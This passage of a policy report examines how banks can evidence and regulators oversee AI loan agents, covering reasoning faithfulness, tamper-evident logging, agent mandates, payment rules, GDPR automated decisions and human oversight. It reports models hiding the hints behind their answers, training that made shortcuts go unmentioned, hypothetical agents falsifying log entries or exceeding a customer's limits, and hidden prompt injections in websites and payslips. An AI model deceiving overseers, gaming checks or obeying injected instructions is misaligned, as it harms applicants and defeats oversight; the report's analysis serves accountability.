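Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a trace, which records events, this text is another output of the model, and it may leave out what actually drove the decision. For the courier, it might be "Income is irregular and too low to support the repayments, so I will decline." Because this reads like an explanation, a bank will be tempted to give it to anyone who asks for one, including an applicant with a legal right to it.

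In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a reviewer should not take a detailed account as a sign of honesty.

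Those models date from early 2025, and the percentages will not apply to current ones, but the problem remains. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI still finds the reasoning text useful because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

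Training can accidentally make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

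A bank could make a similar mistake without training anything. Suppose a reviewer finds the sentence "the applicant's surname suggests recent immigration" in a trace, and an engineer adds an instruction never to mention nationality. The sentence disappears, but the surname may still influence the decisions, and the bank has lost the evidence that would have prompted it to check.

Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of a fault than of its absence. A reference to the applicant's surname gives the regulator good grounds to investigate. If the text refers only to income, the surname may still have played a part, so the regulator should ask for the test in which the bank changes the name and runs the file again. A regulator could reasonably use the text to decide what to investigate, but should not accept it alone as proof of why the bank refused a loan. Some suppliers give their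 customers only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence.

If fixed code makes the final calculation, the bank can instead tell the courier that it counted £1,450 of income and £1,388 of spending, leaving £62, which is too little for repayments of £140. The courier can check those figures and see that £420 is missing.

### Showing that nobody changed the trace

A regulator who reads the trace in an investigation needs to know that it hasn't been changed since February. Section 177 of the Financial Services and Markets Act makes it a crime to falsify or destroy documents that a person knows or suspects are relevant to an investigation. But if someone edits an ordinary log file, the file may not show it.

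Tamper-evident logging makes such changes visible. When the system stores step 12, it calculates a hash from the content of that step and the hash of step 11. Step 13 includes the hash of step 12, and so on. If somebody later changes "three pages" to "four pages" at step 11, the hash of that step no longer matches, nor does any hash after it.

This does not stop a person who controls the whole log, because they can edit step 11 and recalculate everything that follows. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as a commercial timestamping service. An insider could still rewrite the bank's copy but could not change the hash the bank sent out in February. The outside party needs no customer data.

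A regulator can check a single case without receiving the rest of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes how to arrange hashes in a tree so that the number needed to check one record grows with the logarithm of the number of records in the log. The UK bank's loan agent records about 10,000 steps a day. To prove that one step was in that day's log, the bank would need to show the regulator the step and 14 hashes, because 2^14 is the first power of two above 10,000.

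Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the loan agent writes its own log, it can record that it opened a bank statement when it did not, and the hashes will still match. Separate software between the agent and its tools should therefore write the trace as each call goes through, and the agent should have no permission to edit or switch off that software. Numbering the entries would also help reviewers notice a gap.

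MiFID record-keeping rules for investment business already require firms to prevent manipulation of records and to make corrections easy to identify. The rules do not prescribe hashes, and the FCA has not required them for consumer loans. A bank that keeps well-protected logs on a separate system may satisfy its supervisor without hashes. But adding them costs little compared with a dispute, years later, over whether somebody at the bank altered the only copy.

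### When the customer sends an agent

The loan agent gets its authority from the bank, which can look up who granted each permission. The authority of a customer's own agent is harder to check. Suppose a customer asks a personal agent to find a loan of up to £3,000, but the agent applies for £5,000 because the UK bank charges a lower rate on larger loans.

Mills reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026. In the UK, Mills found that about one in five adults were open to AI making financial decisions for them. But the UK has no register of companies that operate agents and no requirement to verify an agent. When an agent applies for a product, the bank may be unable to tell whether it is an impostor.

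According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to be able to recognise an agent, check the customer's consent and the limits of the agent's powers, and help the customer when there is a problem. The regulator's November page on agents leaves firms to work out how. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms need to consider whether consumers understand how much authority they have delegated. In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA says their options include approving each transaction and letting the agent act within limits set beforehand.

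In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators set out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) then set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a single agent, such as a retail assistant, could raise concerns for all four regulators. Firms might therefore have to use the same record of a customer's consent to answer questions about a payment, a privacy complaint and a misleading sales claim.

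The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, could soon apply this to a real product, Meta's personal agent Muse, which launched in the UK on 24 November. That day, the CMA (2026) told suppliers that consumers must be able to control easily what an agent can access and how much it can do alone. Consumers also need to know what effect each choice will have, and the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had changed its terms after discussions with the CMA. In joint advice, the CMA and the ICO suggest that people start with the most limited mode and check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing.

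These duties fall on the agent's supplier, but they affect the quality of the bank's evidence. If a customer pressed a button marked "Help me with my finances", a lender could hardly claim that the customer had agreed to borrow £5,000. A record of the exact wording, the limits the customer chose and any later changes would be much better evidence of what the customer authorised.

### What a usable mandate would contain

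Mills names six building blocks for a market in which agents act for consumers: data, identity, authorisation and delegation, payments, liability attribution, and supervision and audit. For the loan application, these amount to a mandate, which is a record of what the customer has allowed the agent to do. It would identify the customer and the agent, list the permitted actions and limits, and have an expiry date. The customer must be able to revoke it at any time. Mills argues that the firm must then show that each action falls within a delegation that is still in force and properly scoped, because the customer may have consented days or weeks earlier.

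A digital token is one way to build this. The customer proves their identity to the UK bank and allows the agent to apply for one loan of up to £3,000 before 30 June. The bank issues a signed token with those limits, and the agent presents it with each request. The bank checks the signature, the limits, the date and whether the customer has cancelled, then stores the result in the trace. It would reject the application for £5,000 automatically. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that regulators may seek this type of framework, with tokens limited in time and scope.

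But each bank could design its own token. Mills reports that the market is developing two incompatible sets of standards for verifying agents, one for commerce and payments and one for identity within businesses. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, lacks strong identity guarantees, a clear mandate structure and strong audit standards. If a customer cancels an agent's authority on one platform, that authority may still work on another.

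A token also cannot show whether the agent understood the customer. If the customer wanted the lowest total cost but the agent looked for the lowest monthly payment, an application for £3,000 over five years would be within the mandate but not what the customer wanted. Mills calls information about the customer's aims "goal data" and warns that an agent without good goal data will competently pursue the wrong objective. The bank will rarely see this data, so it would have to ask the customer.

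The Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the debtor to sign a regulated credit agreement, but allows someone else to sign for the lender. The wording suggests that a customer's agent could fill in the form but not sign it. If the agreement isn't properly signed, the lender generally needs a court order to enforce it. So the UK bank would be wise to treat the agent's application as a draft and ask the customer to confirm the amount, term and cost in the bank's app.

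### Payments by an agent

UK and EU payment rules also assume that a person is present. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and PSD2, the EU directive they came from, a customer making an electronic payment normally has to pass strong customer authentication. This requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

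As Pinsent Masons points out, an agent cannot provide a fingerprint, and existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives. A customer could give it a password, but customers have a duty to keep such details safe. If a court considered this grossly negligent, the customer might have to bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment. How well the rules fit depends on how much the agent decides:

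| Arrangement | Fit with authentication rules |
|---|---|
| The customer approves each payment in the bank's app | Good, because the customer sees the amount and payee |
| The agent sets up equal monthly payments to one payee | Good, if the customer authenticates the series at the start |
| The agent moves varying amounts between the customer's own accounts, within limits | Fairly good in the UK, where open banking has a procedure for this |
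| The agent chooses the payee and amount weeks later | Poor, because the customer had no specific payment to approve |

The open banking procedure is called a variable recurring payment. The customer authenticates once and sets limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month. A regulated provider can then make payments within those limits. The largest UK banks must support this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Mills argues that the open banking consent model cannot accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. That is true of an agent that shops around, but one that only moves spare cash into savings could almost work under the present rules. Mills expects PSD3, the EU's planned replacement for PSD2, to address how customers authorise agents.

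Under the UK regulations and PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record of the payment instrument's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, so a log that shows only a valid token may be insufficient. The bank would also want the mandate, with evidence that the customer had agreed to it and had not revoked it.

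Suppose a customer allows an agent to spend up to £200 on a washing machine repair. If the agent pays £900, the payment is outside the mandate and looks unauthorised, so the customer's bank would probably have to refund it. If the agent pays £180 to a bad repairer, the customer has probably authorised the payment and would have to complain to the repairer. If hidden instructions on a fraudster's website trick the agent into paying £180 to the wrong account, it is unclear who would bear the loss. UK payment firms must reimburse many victims of fraud who were deceived into sending money, but here the fraudster deceived the software without the customer's knowledge. Pinsent Masons expects that the reimbursement rules will need to be extended to cover manipulated agents.

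According to Albu, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. Mills predicts that a firm that cannot settle who bears a loss will ask the customer to confirm every step. That defeats much of the purpose of having an agent, but for now it gives the firm its best record of who authorised the payment.

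## What do data protection regulators want to see when an agent decides about people?

The courier whose application the loan agent refused in February can complain to the bank and to the UK's data protection regulator, which still publishes as the ICO (now short for Information Commission's Office). The regulator will ask what the agent did with the courier's bank statement, whether software may lawfully make such a decision alone, and how the courier can challenge the decision. It will have little interest in whether the bank lends prudently.

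### The bank must be able to prove it

The UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left the EU and has since amended its own copy, so the group's two banks follow separate but similar laws. Under both, an organisation must have a lawful reason to use personal data, use it only for a stated purpose, keep it accurate and protect it. Article 5(2) adds the accountability principle. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, this principle makes organisations responsible for complying and requires them to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

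This puts the bank in a weaker position than its head of retail lending. The FCA has to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps, but a bank that handled the courier's data properly may still have broken data protection law if it kept no evidence of doing so. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers stole personal data from it. When people sued for compensation, the agency had to prove that its security had been appropriate.

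The bank can't blame the agent either. An agent is not a legal entity, according to *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents. A firm may not fully control how its agent behaves, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

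The ICO also sees a conflict between accuracy and accountability. If the bank split the loan agent into five specialised agents, each might do its task better, but the bank would find it harder to tell which data they had used and where they had made the decision. The ICO is unsure whether firms can monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need other agents to do it.

### The bank, the agent builder and the model supplier

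A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Most duties fall on the controller, including the duty to justify an automated decision. Suppose the banking group hires a company to build the loan agent and run it on that company's servers, where it calls the supplier's language model. Each company's role depends on what it does with the data, and one company can have different roles for different activities:

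| Activity | Likely roles |
|---|---|
| The agent decides an application on the bank's instructions | The bank is controller. The builder is its processor, and the supplier is a processor working for the builder |
| The bank runs the builder's software on its own servers | The bank is controller. The builder has no role, because it never handles the data |
| The supplier keeps payslips to train its next model | The supplier is a controller for the training, and the bank must justify having given it the payslips |
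| The credit bureau compiles a file and sends it to the bank | The bureau and the bank are separate controllers |
| The bank and the builder decide together to pool applicants' data for a fraud tool | They are joint controllers and must agree who does what |

Under Article 28, a supplier that starts deciding why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, even if its contract calls it a processor. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO wants organisations to have evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. Banks are subject to the same law, so the UK bank could show the supplier's retention settings, the companies that receive applicants' data, and a diagram of where a payslip goes during a run.

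An agent can make that diagram wrong. If the loan agent receives a payslip in Polish and sends it to an online translation service that nobody approved, the bank has a new processor without the contract that Article 28 requires. The simplest way to prevent this is to limit the agent to a fixed list of services. The regulator has not yet settled how the companies should exchange the information they need. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator asked in October what developers should tell the firms that use their agents so that those firms can work out the roles.

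### The UK test for an automated decision

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this and a related reform as the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit. The ICO described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply retroactively. If the loan agent refused the courier on 9 February 2026, it did so four days after they took effect.

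The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, breaks the test into three questions. For the loan agent, the answers would be:

1. Does the system make a decision about a person? Yes, because it approves or refuses the application.
2. Does the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect? Yes. An approval leads to a binding contract, and a recital in the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.
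3. Does the decision lack meaningful human involvement? Yes, for most applications, because no employee sees them. For the rest, the answer depends on what the employee actually does.

On the third question, Article 22A requires the bank to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, as the agent does when it works out what the courier can afford.

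The loan agent therefore makes significant automated decisions, about 10,000 a month at the UK bank. It may do so on most of the usual lawful grounds, but a lender could easily breach two restrictions in Article 22B by accident.

Special category data includes data about health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* contrasts the relaxed rules for decisions made without such data with the stricter rules for decisions that use it. If a decision relies even partly on such data, the bank needs the applicant's explicit consent or, in narrower circumstances, a contractual or legal need combined with a substantial public interest. Bank statements contain many clues to such data, such as a monthly payment to a union. A human underwriter might ignore that payment, but nobody can be sure that a language model does. In its January report,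 the ICO tells firms to assess whether an agent could infer and use special category data, and suggests technical restrictions as one remedy.

The bank could have ordinary code replace payees' names with neutral labels before the language model reads the statement, so that £15 to a union becomes "regular spending, £15". It would then need to test how often the code misses a name. It could also take files with a union payment, change the payee to a gym and rerun them, as it does when testing applicants' names.

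The other restriction, in Article 22B, bars a solely automated significant decision if the processing for that decision relies, even in part, on recognised legitimate interests. This is a list of purposes that the 2025 Act made easier to rely on. It includes preventing crime, so a compliance officer might well choose it as the lawful ground for the loan agent's fraud check. That choice could make thousands of decisions unlawful. The bank can avoid this by relying on ordinary legitimate interests instead, which requires it to weigh its own interests against the applicant's.

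Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that change what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and that add safeguards.

### What the UK bank owes the applicant

Under Article 22C, the bank must tell people about the significant automated decisions it makes about them. It must also let them comment on a decision, contest it, and have a person at the bank intervene. The bank can do all of this after the agent decides.

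If the agent refuses 4,000 people a month, 5% of them ask for a person to review the decision, and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take 100 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. A bank that says it cannot afford the safeguards would struggle to persuade the regulator. The evidence would be the refusal letter, the time applicants waited for a review, and the number of decisions that reviewers changed.

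But these safeguards depend on people objecting. Few of the borrowers whose savings the loan agent mistook for income would have complained, because the mistake got them the loan. Many people with a valid objection stay silent too. The ICO warns in its draft guidance that people in precarious financial situations may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. A low rate of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the agent makes good decisions.

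### The sister bank needs an exception

In the euro area, Article 22 of the EU GDPR still gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an applicant does not have to invoke it. The sister bank can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant express a view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

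It is difficult to show that automation is "necessary". Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018, it is not necessary if a less intrusive method would be effective. The sister bank can argue that its applicants expect an answer within minutes and that it receives too many applications for staff to decide. An opponent would reply that bank staff decided small loans for decades. If the sister bank sent all self-employed applicants to staff, as a cautious validator would, it would weaken its case by showing that staff can do the work.

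Consent is safer only if applicants have a real choice. An applicant who refuses it must be able to get a decision from staff on the same terms, so the bank has to keep the human process that the agent was supposed to replace. The bank would show the regulator records of the wording of the choice, the share of applicants who chose staff, and the waiting times and approval rates for each route.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the argument about necessity as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its change to Article 22 of the GDPR would have let a bank rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The first compromise between member states, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), went to national officials in February. A draft of it no longer contained the change to Article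 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council prepared a second compromise for a meeting on 24 April, and Barczentewicz complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was still reshaping the law in June. The changes to the GDPR had therefore not passed by June, and any final text would also need the European Parliament's agreement. The amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July has a similar name but is a separate law.

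### Which of the 30 steps is the decision?

These rules apply to "a decision", which presumes a single one. With a scorecard, the bank makes that decision by comparing the score with a cut-off. The loan agent makes dozens of small choices in a run, and the one that settles the outcome may come long before the agent writes "refused".

The Court of Justice dealt with a simpler version of this problem in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation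 because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

Suppose the sister bank adds an underwriter who approves or refuses each loan after looking at the agent's figure for the applicant's surplus income. If the underwriter nearly always follows the figure, a court applying SCHUFA could find that the agent's calculation was the decision. The bank would then need an exception under Article 22 even though an underwriter signed off on the loan. If the bank bought the income assessments from a company that ran its own agent, that company might be making automated decisions too. These are inferences from SCHUFA, which concerned a credit score, not an agent.

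UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it. The ICO raises a related concern in its draft guidance, warning that a firm that misidentifies the actual decision can easily be wrong about whether a person was involved at the right point. A member of staff who approves the wording of every refusal letter is involved in the process, but not in the decision to refuse.

The decisive error in the courier's case came at step 11, when the document reader dropped a page. The affordability code then applied its formula correctly to the wrong income. A right to contest the refusal does little to help the courier if the reviewer only rechecks the formula. The reviewer needs the original statement and the power to correct the income figure.

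Other choices decide an outcome without a refusal. Suppose the loan agent asks 2,000 applicants a month for another document, 400 never reply, and the bank closes their files as "withdrawn". The bank has recorded no refusals for those 400, but if the agent asks self-employed people for documents three times as often as salaried people, its requests may decide who gets a loan. The bank should probably treat the request, or at least the closure, as part of a significant decision, and tell those applicants how to reach a person.

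The bank can find the decisive steps by experiment. It could take 500 stored applications, change the result of one step within a plausible range, and rerun the steps that follow. If changing the document reader's output reverses 120 decisions and changing the address check's reverses three, the bank knows to concentrate its controls on the document reader. The ICO does not have a finished answer. Rijo reports that one of its October requests was for evidence on how logging can support compliant decisions made in several stages.

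### An explanation the applicant can use

People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice clarified this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

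So the sister bank could not satisfy an applicant by sending the full trace of 30 steps. If the courier had applied there with the same figures in euros, a useful letter would give the income and spending the agent had counted and add, "You would have needed another €78 a month to afford this loan."

The bank also has to check that such a statement is true. If fixed code makes the final decision, a single calculation is enough. If the language model makes it, the bank would have to rerun the application many times with the extra €78, and might find that the agent approves it in only 70% of runs. The promise in the letter would be wrong in the other 30%. This is another reason to leave the final calculation to code.

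The supplier may object that its model is a trade secret. The Court ruled that the controller must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's rights. The sister bank's contract should therefore allow it to pass the supplier's information to an authority.

UK applicants keep a right to information about the logic, but this judgment does not bind UK courts either. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* notes that the UK replaced its Article 22 just as the Court was clarifying the right to an explanation. For the banking group, one letter that meets the stricter EU standard would be simpler than two.

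### What the authorities have published on agents

The ICO's January report gives its early thoughts and imposes no new duties. Its main finding is that an agent's design, including which tools and databases the firm lets it use, affects how the law applies. The report's examples of poor design are agents that have no clear purpose or can reach databases they do not need.

Firmer UK guidance is still to come. In May the ICO (2026) planned guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI for the following 12 months. On 13 November it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the March draft is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), although that version explains a law that has changed.

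The ICO has set out its thinking in most detail in a 37-page call for evidence, open from 8 October to 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that it covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO describes the challenge, its expectations and the evidence it wants. It asks 30 questions, including eight on transparency. It wants, for instance, real examples of how firms assessed whether a new use of data was compatible with the original purpose. The answers will inform the statutory code.

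Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, describes the call as the clearest view of what the regulator intends to ask later, though it is not a rule. That seems right. A bank that can already answer the questions relevant to its agent will have little to fear from the eventual guidance. Heaton also reports that ten large AI developers have made or promised changes after the ICO examined how they use personal data. The ICO accepts that some problems remain unsolved, such as how to remove a person's details from a model already trained on them.

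Spain's authority, the AEPD, went into more technical detail in February. Its 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), covers controls on memory, tools, updates and escalation to staff. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* summarises the guide's message as neither uncritical adoption nor outright rejection. According to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the controller must design and document the data flows, and the roles of controller and processor need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services. The guide binds the sister bank's authority only if the bank is in Spain, but other authorities may well borrow from it.

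The European Data Protection Board does not appear to have issued guidelines specifically about agents. Under its most relevant text, a December 2024 opinion on AI models, a firm that deploys another company's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The sister bank cannot inspect the supplier's training data, but it can ask where the data came from, check whether any authority has ruled against the supplier, and keep the answers.

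### What the impact assessment should contain

The firm brings most of this evidence together in the impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, so both banks need one before the loan agent goes live. It must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people, and set out measures to address those risks. Each bank must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one.

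The banks cannot simply reuse the scorecard's assessment. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) explains that adding an agent often changes the processing enough to require a new look at compliance. A useful assessment contains statements that somebody could find to be false:

| Topic | Weak entry | Entry that a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "To improve the lending experience" | To decide this application. Engineers may use masked copies for tests; nobody may use the statements for marketing |
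| Data access | "Relevant customer data" | The form, the identity result, the credit file and three months of statements, with access ending when the run ends |
| Accuracy | "The model is highly accurate" | Error rates for income by type of applicant, the threshold for sending cases to staff, and how applicants can correct a figure |
| Security | "The supplier has strong security" | Results of 200 attempts to influence the agent through instructions hidden in payslips |
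| Memory | "The agent learns from experience" | The agent deletes its working notes after each run and cannot read notes about other applicants |

The ICO is particularly worried about firms defining purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. It also rejects giving an agent access to data just because it might be useful in future. Some people it consulted argued that an agent performs better with more context. This may be true, but the bank can test it. If the loan agent makes equally good decisions with three months of statements as with 12, the bank has no case for collecting the other nine months.

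A high average accuracy rate is not enough. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so the courier's recorded income of £1,450 was inaccurate even if the agent gets 99.9% of incomes right. The bank must correct it and any copies sent to other systems. The ICO warns that an agent can pass an invented or misread fact through several stages of a decision, or to other agents, making its source hard to find. An assessment should therefore show where each extracted figure goes.

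If none of the 200 hidden instructions changes a decision, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of that kind of attack is about 1.5%, though an attacker can try another kind. The AEPD's guide includes a "Rule of 2", a name that comes from security engineering. In Meta's version, published in October 2025, an agent working without supervision should do no more than two of three things in a session: read untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and change something or communicate externally. The loan agent does all three, so under that rule the bank would need supervision by a person or some other reliable check, such as the separate check of income figures against the statements.

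An agent's assessment also has to cover memory, which a scorecard's never did. A language model does not usually change between runs, so developers may let an agent save notes and read them later. Suppose the loan agent misreads several payslips from one delivery company and saves the note "drivers for this company overstate their income". It may then refuse loans to other drivers who have not overstated theirs. The ICO's report says that wrong information in an agent's memory can affect multiple decisions, and that fixing it may take anything from a simple reset to a more fundamental repair. A note about an identifiable person is also personal data, so the bank has to find it if that person asks for a copy or for its deletion.

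The AEPD's measures include separate compartments for memory, strict retention periods and switching storage off. For the loan agent, switching off lasting memory seems best. If engineers learn something useful about payslips, they can put it in the prompt, where validators will see the change. An agent that saves its own lessons can alter later decisions without any entry in the bank's record of changes.

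The bank has to review the assessment when the risks change, for example because of a new data source, a higher loan limit or a new supplier. The ICO expects oversight to be harder for data protection officers when staff can create agents for a short task and delete them afterwards. If lending staff connect a new tool to the agent without telling the officer, the assessment no longer describes the agent the bank is using.

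### Snap: an assessment rejected, then accepted

The ICO's case about Snap's chatbot, My AI, shows how the regulator judges such a document. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched My AI in early 2023 using OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap's pre-launch risk assessment did not adequately cover the risks of generative AI, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. If the ICO had made the notice final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment.

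After a more thorough review, Snap revised the assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation, satisfied that the revised assessment complied with the law and that Snap had shown it had appropriate protections in place. The ICO did not fine Snap, but it called the case a warning to the industry to assess risks before bringing products to market.

The case is unusually useful because the same regulator rejected and then accepted evidence about the same product. Snap had an assessment from the start, but the regulator accepted only a version that dealt with the particular technology and the people at risk. For the loan agent, the equivalent of Snap's teenagers might be self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, or people whose statements reveal an illness. An assessment that discussed "customers" in general would have much the same weakness as Snap's original.

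Snap's chatbot, My AI, did not decide who could borrow money, so the ICO did not have to consider the rules on automated decisions. My AI also stayed available while Snap corrected its paperwork, but a lender may not be given the same leeway. Seven months passed between the preliminary notice and the end of the case. In that time, the UK bank's loan agent would have decided 70,000 applications.

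## What shows that human oversight works?

The UK bank could take the loan agent's decisions outside the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each one, provided that the employee's involvement is meaningful. It could also present those approvals to the FCA as a control. An approval is useful evidence only if the employee would have noticed a wrong decision and changed it, and experiments suggest that people who supervise software often miss its mistakes.

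### What regulators mean by oversight

In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
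5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and expects the firm to keep a record of what the person did. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. This fits the wording of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the guidance will inform the statutory code on AI, which the ICO must consider when it decides on enforcement.

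Firms often misjudge whether they meet this test. More than 30 employers voluntarily described their hiring tools to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The resulting report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to the sister bank's loan agent from December 2027. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and interrupt it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people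 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every loan.

The FCA's lending rules do not require that either, and UK financial regulators do not appear to have published an equivalent of the ICO's list. Mills expects financial firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high-value or matters to a customer's outcome. A person might approve an action beforehand, supervise the agent while it runs, or review only exceptions.

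| | ICO (draft guidance) | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (law, from December 2027) | Mills (recommendations to the FCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias | New skills as staff move from doing work to overseeing it |
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | Firms decide where they need human approval and how to record challenge |
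| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | Enough to interpret the output correctly | Firms decide what reviewers should see |
| Time | Review before the decision takes effect; no minimum | No minimum | Warning about overloaded reviewers |
| Cases covered | Every decision that the firm describes as having human involvement | Depends on risk, autonomy and context | Depends on risk and whether the firm can reverse the action |

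The most direct advice on review time is in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. It tells organisations to give reviewers enough time, and to allow more for judgements than for simple classification. The EDPS presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

The UK bank can therefore run the loan agent without a person approving each case, if it accepts that the decisions are solely automated and gives applicants the legal safeguards. Claiming human involvement that it cannot demonstrate is riskier.

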